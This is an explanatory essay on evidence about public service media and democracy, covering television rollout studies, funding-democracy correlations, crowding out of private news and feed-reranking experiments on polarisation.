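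The British figures also give a reason to doubt the other results. Regular viewers of ITV news knew less than similar people who seldom watched it, but watching the news is very unlikely to have reduced their knowledge. The comparison group probably included many BBC viewers, but this does not seem to explain the gap, which grew to 0.38 when the researchers accounted for BBC and ITV viewing together. ITV viewers therefore probably differed from other people in some way that the matching missed, and BBC viewers may have too. Soroka and colleagues say that matching reduces this problem without solving it.

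A better method is to question the same people more than once and see who learns. Soroka and colleagues cite a study by Jenssen that did this in Norway and found no evidence that public news taught people more than commercial news, even though Norway has the largest gain in the table. They also cite Popescu and Toka's comparison of 35 countries, which linked public broadcasting to greater knowledge only among the people who knew least to begin with. If that result is right, it supports the case for universality, since a subscription service is least likely to reach those people.

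### When television arrived

Television reached different places in different years, often for reasons unrelated to who lived there, such as mountains or the order in which engineers built transmitters. Researchers can therefore compare places that had television with places that did not yet have it. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) uses this method for the United States. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (Sørensen, 2019) applies it to Norway, where the state broadcaster began a television service in 1960 and took more than two decades to reach the whole country. *The Impact of Commercial Television on Turnout and Public Policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) studies the cable channels that spread through Norway after 1981.

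Canada provides the closest comparison of public and private television. Until 1958, a local market could have a public station or a private one but not both, so viewers could not choose between them. In *From Couch to Poll*, Bühler and Dickens (2024) simulated 500 alternative orders in which engineers could have switched on the transmitters to calculate each district's expected signal strength. They then compared districts whose actual signal was stronger than expected with those whose signal was weaker.

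| What arrived | Effect on turnout |
|---|---|
| Commercial television in the United States | Fell, accounting for a quarter to a half of the decline since mid-century |
| State television in Norway | Rose modestly, in national and local elections |
| Commercial cable television in Norway | Fell in municipal elections |
| Public television in Canada | Fell by 2.1 percentage points |
| Private television in Canada | No detectable change |

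The American and Norwegian results support the case for public broadcasting, but the Canadian ones do not. Bühler and Dickens attribute the difference to local news. Canada's private stations carried more than twice as much local information as its public ones, because it was cheap to make. Brock University's *Economics Professor Andrew Dickens Examines How Local TV News Shapes Political Engagement* (2026) adds that the private stations also showed the public broadcaster's national programmes, so their viewers got both. In the United States, television drew people away from newspapers and radio, which had covered local politics better. In Norway, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017), state television replaced radio as a source of political news but did not reduce newspaper subscriptions, so people kept their main source of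 local news.

The 2026 version of Bühler and Dickens's study, summarised in 190researchblog's *National Content, Local Consequences*, also found that Canadian members of parliament from districts with public television spoke less about their constituencies and voted with their parties more often. Sitting members gained an advantage of about 11% over challengers. The 2024 version found no such advantage, so that result depends on the details of the analysis.

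The Canadian government wanted television to give a young country a shared culture, an aim much like universality. It may have achieved this, but with some harm to local democracy. A public service that shows everyone the same national stories could leave tenants knowing more about the prime minister and less about the council that plans to demolish their homes. The policy lesson probably concerns local reporting rather than ownership, since a public station could also have carried local news.

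### Funding and healthy democracies

Neff and Pickard (2021), in *Funding Democracy*, compared public media in 33 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries on their elections, government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. Countries' democracy scores had a Spearman correlation (a measure of how closely two rankings agree, from −1 to 1) of 0.75 with their public broadcasters' total income per person. The correlation was 0.68 for income from public sources alone and 0.38 for audience share.

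However, the correlation between democracy and national income per person was 0.73, and richer countries also spent more public money on their broadcasters, with a correlation of 0.69. A standard formula shows how much of the link between democracy (D) and public funding (F) remains after allowing for national income (G):

(r_DF − r_DG × r_FG) ÷ √[(1 − r_DG²)(1 − r_FG²)]

The original correlation is 0.68, and the two variables correlate with national income at 0.73 and 0.69, so controlling for income lowers the correlation to about 0.36. National income therefore accounts for roughly half of the original correlation, and other differences between countries could account for some of the rest.

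Healthy democracies also have reasons to fund public media. Voters who trust their government are more willing to pay a tax for broadcasting, and ministers who accept criticism are more willing to fund broadcasters that may criticise them. A government that wants to weaken democracy withdraws its support, as when Slovakia's governing parties abolished a broadcaster they accused of bias. In such a case, democracy declines first and public media suffer as a result. The Democracy Index also counts media freedom as part of civil liberties, so a country with an independent broadcaster may score higher partly by definition.

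Neff and Pickard also found that countries that fund their broadcasters several years ahead had higher democracy scores. Only seven of the 33 countries did so, and four of those were Nordic. Their analysis of funding rules did not control for national income, so the link may exist simply because rich, stable countries provide secure funding.

The choice of countries also limits the study. Neff and Pickard left out authoritarian states and mostly chose the strongest democracies in each region, to avoid broadcasters that exist to speak for the government. That was sensible for their purpose, but readers cannot learn from this sample what happens when an authoritarian government spends heavily on state media.

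The researchers who compared public media funding and democracy across countries say their comparison does not show that one causes the other. They suggest a "virtuous circle" in which wealth, public media and democracy strengthen each other. Their university was less careful, announcing the study under the headline *Public Media Can Improve Our ‘Flawed’ Democracy*. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to follow countries for decades and check whether changes in funding usually come before or after changes in democracy.

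### Whether public news drives out private news

Suppose the BBC reported on the town's water supply for free. Some of the newspaper's 10,000 keen readers might no longer pay £6 for its investigation, and the newspaper might drop the investigation. Economists call this crowding out. News Media Europe (2026), which represents private publishers, accuses public broadcasters of "uncontrolled expansion" and of creating state-funded newspapers that compete with the commercial press.

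*Crowding Out* (Sehl, Fletcher and Picard, 2020) looked for this effect in the 28 countries then in the European Union. It compared each market's resources, the audiences of public and commercial providers, and how many people paid for online news, and found "little to no support" for crowding out. The Reuters Institute's *Does public service media crowd out private news publishers?* explains that commercial news sites did not reach significantly fewer people in countries where public ones reached more. But with only 28 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.37 to pass the usual test of significance, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

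Rasmus Kleis Nielsen wrote the Reuters Institute article and co-wrote a six-country survey in 2017 that also found no sign of crowding out. He describes a Swiss study in which people who used the public broadcaster read more commercial news than people who did not. He suggests that public news makes people want more news from other publishers. An equally simple explanation is that people who like news use several sources.

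The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, has released further studies by the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum. A Europe-wide study, which the EBU calls independent, found no harm to commercial publishers' reach or revenue (EBU, *New Study*, 2025). In Lithuania, a 1% rise in page views at the public broadcaster was associated with a 0.7% rise at commercial sites (Advanced Television, *Study*, 2026). In Finland, a 1% rise in the public broadcaster's share of page views was associated with a 0.19% rise in traditional publishers' share (EBU, 2026).

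Figures like these can be positive even when crowding out occurs. Suppose the public site in a small country gets 1 million page views on an ordinary day and private sites get 3 million. On election day the public site gets 1.5 million and private sites get 4 million, but private sites would have had 4.2 million without the public site. Interest in the election raises both totals, which hides the 200,000 page views that private sites lost.

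The spread of television gives older but better evidence of cause. Norwegian state television did not reduce newspaper subscriptions. In Canada, television took some readers from daily newspapers, but at a similar rate whether the local station was public or private. This evidence is harder to apply to today's dispute because a broadcaster's website publishes articles much like a newspaper's. The research so far gives little reason to expect serious harm, but none of the modern studies tests what happens when a public news site opens or closes.

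### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In experiments on ranking, researchers assign feeds at random, which avoids the problem that people who choose different media may already differ. They mostly measure affective polarisation, or dislike of people who support the other party. They often do this by asking participants to rate the other party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

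*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version published in *Science*, 2025) tested the effect of hostile political posts on X. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and marked it as hostile if it had at least four. After three days with the ordinary feed, some participants saw fewer hostile posts for a week and others saw more. Researchers compared each group with people whose feeds stayed the same.

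People who saw about 91% fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards, while those who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The true effects could be much smaller or larger, since the range for the first is 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. Participants also felt less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. They did not use X significantly less, and about three-quarters of all participants noticed no change.

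During the 2020 US election, however, researchers working with Meta detected no change in polarisation when they showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order, or demoted sources that shared the users' politics. In 2026 Gauthier and colleagues reported that switching X users between its algorithmic and chronological feeds did not change polarisation either. Piccardi and colleagues may have found an effect because they targeted hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed can contain as much hostility as any other.

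Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with one based on what users said they wanted to see. They found that the political tweets Twitter recommended left users feeling angry or sad, but this finding does not show that a different feed would change their politics.

### Adding news and common ground

A public service is supposed to show people things worth seeing as well as remove hostile posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of adding or promoting better material, three of which other researchers had proposed in a competition. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election and covered 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X and Reddit on computers.

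| Name of the feed | What changed | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning moved up | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same, while insults and outrage moved down | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Posts in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions replaced other political posts | Not significant |
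| Diverse Approval | Posts likely to interest both parties replaced other political posts | Not significant |
| Add News | News from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics filled up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five feeds, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so one barely statistically significant result would be weak evidence by itself. This one is more convincing because all five feeds moved polarisation in the same direction and other experiments have found effects of similar size. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, down from 16,823 in the first, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups.

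Participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X. The results are some evidence against the assumption that a platform must lose business if it ranks posts for the public's benefit.

Add News is the most relevant of the five to public service media. It had a real but tiny effect on polarisation, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. It did not achieve its main purpose, which was to improve people's knowledge of the news. Perhaps participants scrolled past the added stories or had already heard them elsewhere, since few Americans could avoid the news during that election. Most people also use social media mainly on their phones, where the extension did not work.

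People in the Add News group also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the benefit to others was small. Users became slightly less hostile to their neighbours, but the experiment found no effect on support for political violence or on empathy between the parties. Scholars also disagree about whether affective polarisation does much harm to democracy.

More varied news does not always reduce hostility. Levy found in 2021 that people who subscribed to outlets they disagreed with became about one degree less polarised, but a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues found that exposure to opposing views could increase polarisation. Add News also matched its stories to each user's interests, so it did not test whether people benefit from seeing the same things. Nobody has yet tried commonality on live users.

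### What these experiments cannot show

Suppose a researcher gives half of a town's residents a newspaper's investigation into their water supply and shows the other half nothing. The investigation embarrasses the council into repairing the pipes. When the researcher tests everyone's tap water, she finds no difference between the two groups, because they drink from the same pipes. Her experiment is sound, but it misses the investigation's main benefit because that benefit reached everyone.

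Experiments on feeds have the same difficulty. In a simple model, a person's score on some measure of civic health is:

Y = a + bT + cS

Here T is 1 if the person has the new feed and 0 if not, and S is the share of the population that has it. The number b is the effect on a person of having the feed, and c is the effect on them of everyone else having it. A trial that compares people with and without the feed measures only b, because S is the same for both groups. A public good argument is mostly about b + c, the effect of everyone having the feed.

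Suppose getting the feed raises a person's score by 1 point (b), and everyone else getting it raises that score by another 4 (c). A trial with a few thousand people in a country of 50 million would find a gain of 1 point, but giving the feed to everyone would raise scores by 5. If c is −3 instead, the trial would still find a gain of 1 point, but giving everyone the feed would lower scores by 2. The two effects can have opposite signs in practice, as with the students who wanted to be paid to leave TikTok on their own but would have paid for everyone to leave together.

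Stray and colleagues expect the wider effects to be positive. People who feel less hostile would share fewer hostile posts with their friends, and politicians and journalists might write differently if outrage no longer brought them readers. These are reasonable guesses, but creators could learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards, and a national list of 95 approved outlets could take readers from a small newspaper not on it.

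Six months is long for an experiment and probably long enough for users to adjust to a new feed, but it is short compared with the years over which people acquire tastes, newspapers close or a minority becomes familiar to its neighbours. Outside researchers also have little access to the full stock of posts that a platform considers for each user, according to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments. Their extensions mostly rearrange what the platform has already chosen.

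### A study that could show them

The television studies compared whole districts, which suggests a solution. A public broadcaster and a large platform could divide a country into 60 regions and randomly choose 30 to get the new ranking at once. Within those 30, a randomly chosen tenth of users would keep the old ranking. The other 30 regions would wait three years for the new one.

Comparing users who have the new ranking with users who kept the old one in the same region would give the direct effect, b. Comparing those who kept the old ranking with users in regions still waiting for the new one would show most of the wider effect, c, because the two groups differ only in what their neighbours see. Researchers would also survey people who use neither service, since a public good should benefit them too. They could check voting records, newspaper subscriptions and, as in Canada, whether politicians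 talk more about the places they represent.

Such a study needs many regions. People in the same region tend to resemble each other, so each extra person surveyed there adds less information. Researchers allow for this by dividing the number of people by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people surveyed in each region and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in answers that lies between regions. If m is 500 and ρ is 0.01, the 30,000 people surveyed provide about as much information as 5,000 independent respondents. The smallest difference the study could reliably detect would be about 0.08 standard deviations, nearly twice the effect of Add News. Surveying ten times as many people in each region would lower this only to about 0.07. To detect an effect as small as Add News's, the researchers would need about 200 regions, or earlier surveys of the same people to make the comparison more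 precise.

Even this design would miss some effects, because a national newspaper would not change its headlines much for half its readers, and people have friends in other regions. Regions with their own language and media would reduce both problems, but few countries have enough such regions. A government that introduced a prominence rule for public service news could still learn a lot by starting it in randomly chosen regions.

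A rougher test is already possible in the United States, where Congress took back its funding for public broadcasting in 2025 and some local and rural stations lost far more than others. Researchers could compare trends in local knowledge, turnout and newspaper readership in the areas those stations serve with trends in similar areas whose stations relied less on federal money. The areas were not chosen at random, so researchers would first have to check that both groups had been changing in similar ways before the cut. Current's *Why public funding still matters for journalism in a democracy* notes that donations have replaced part of the money, so the comparison may understate the effect of losing a station completely.
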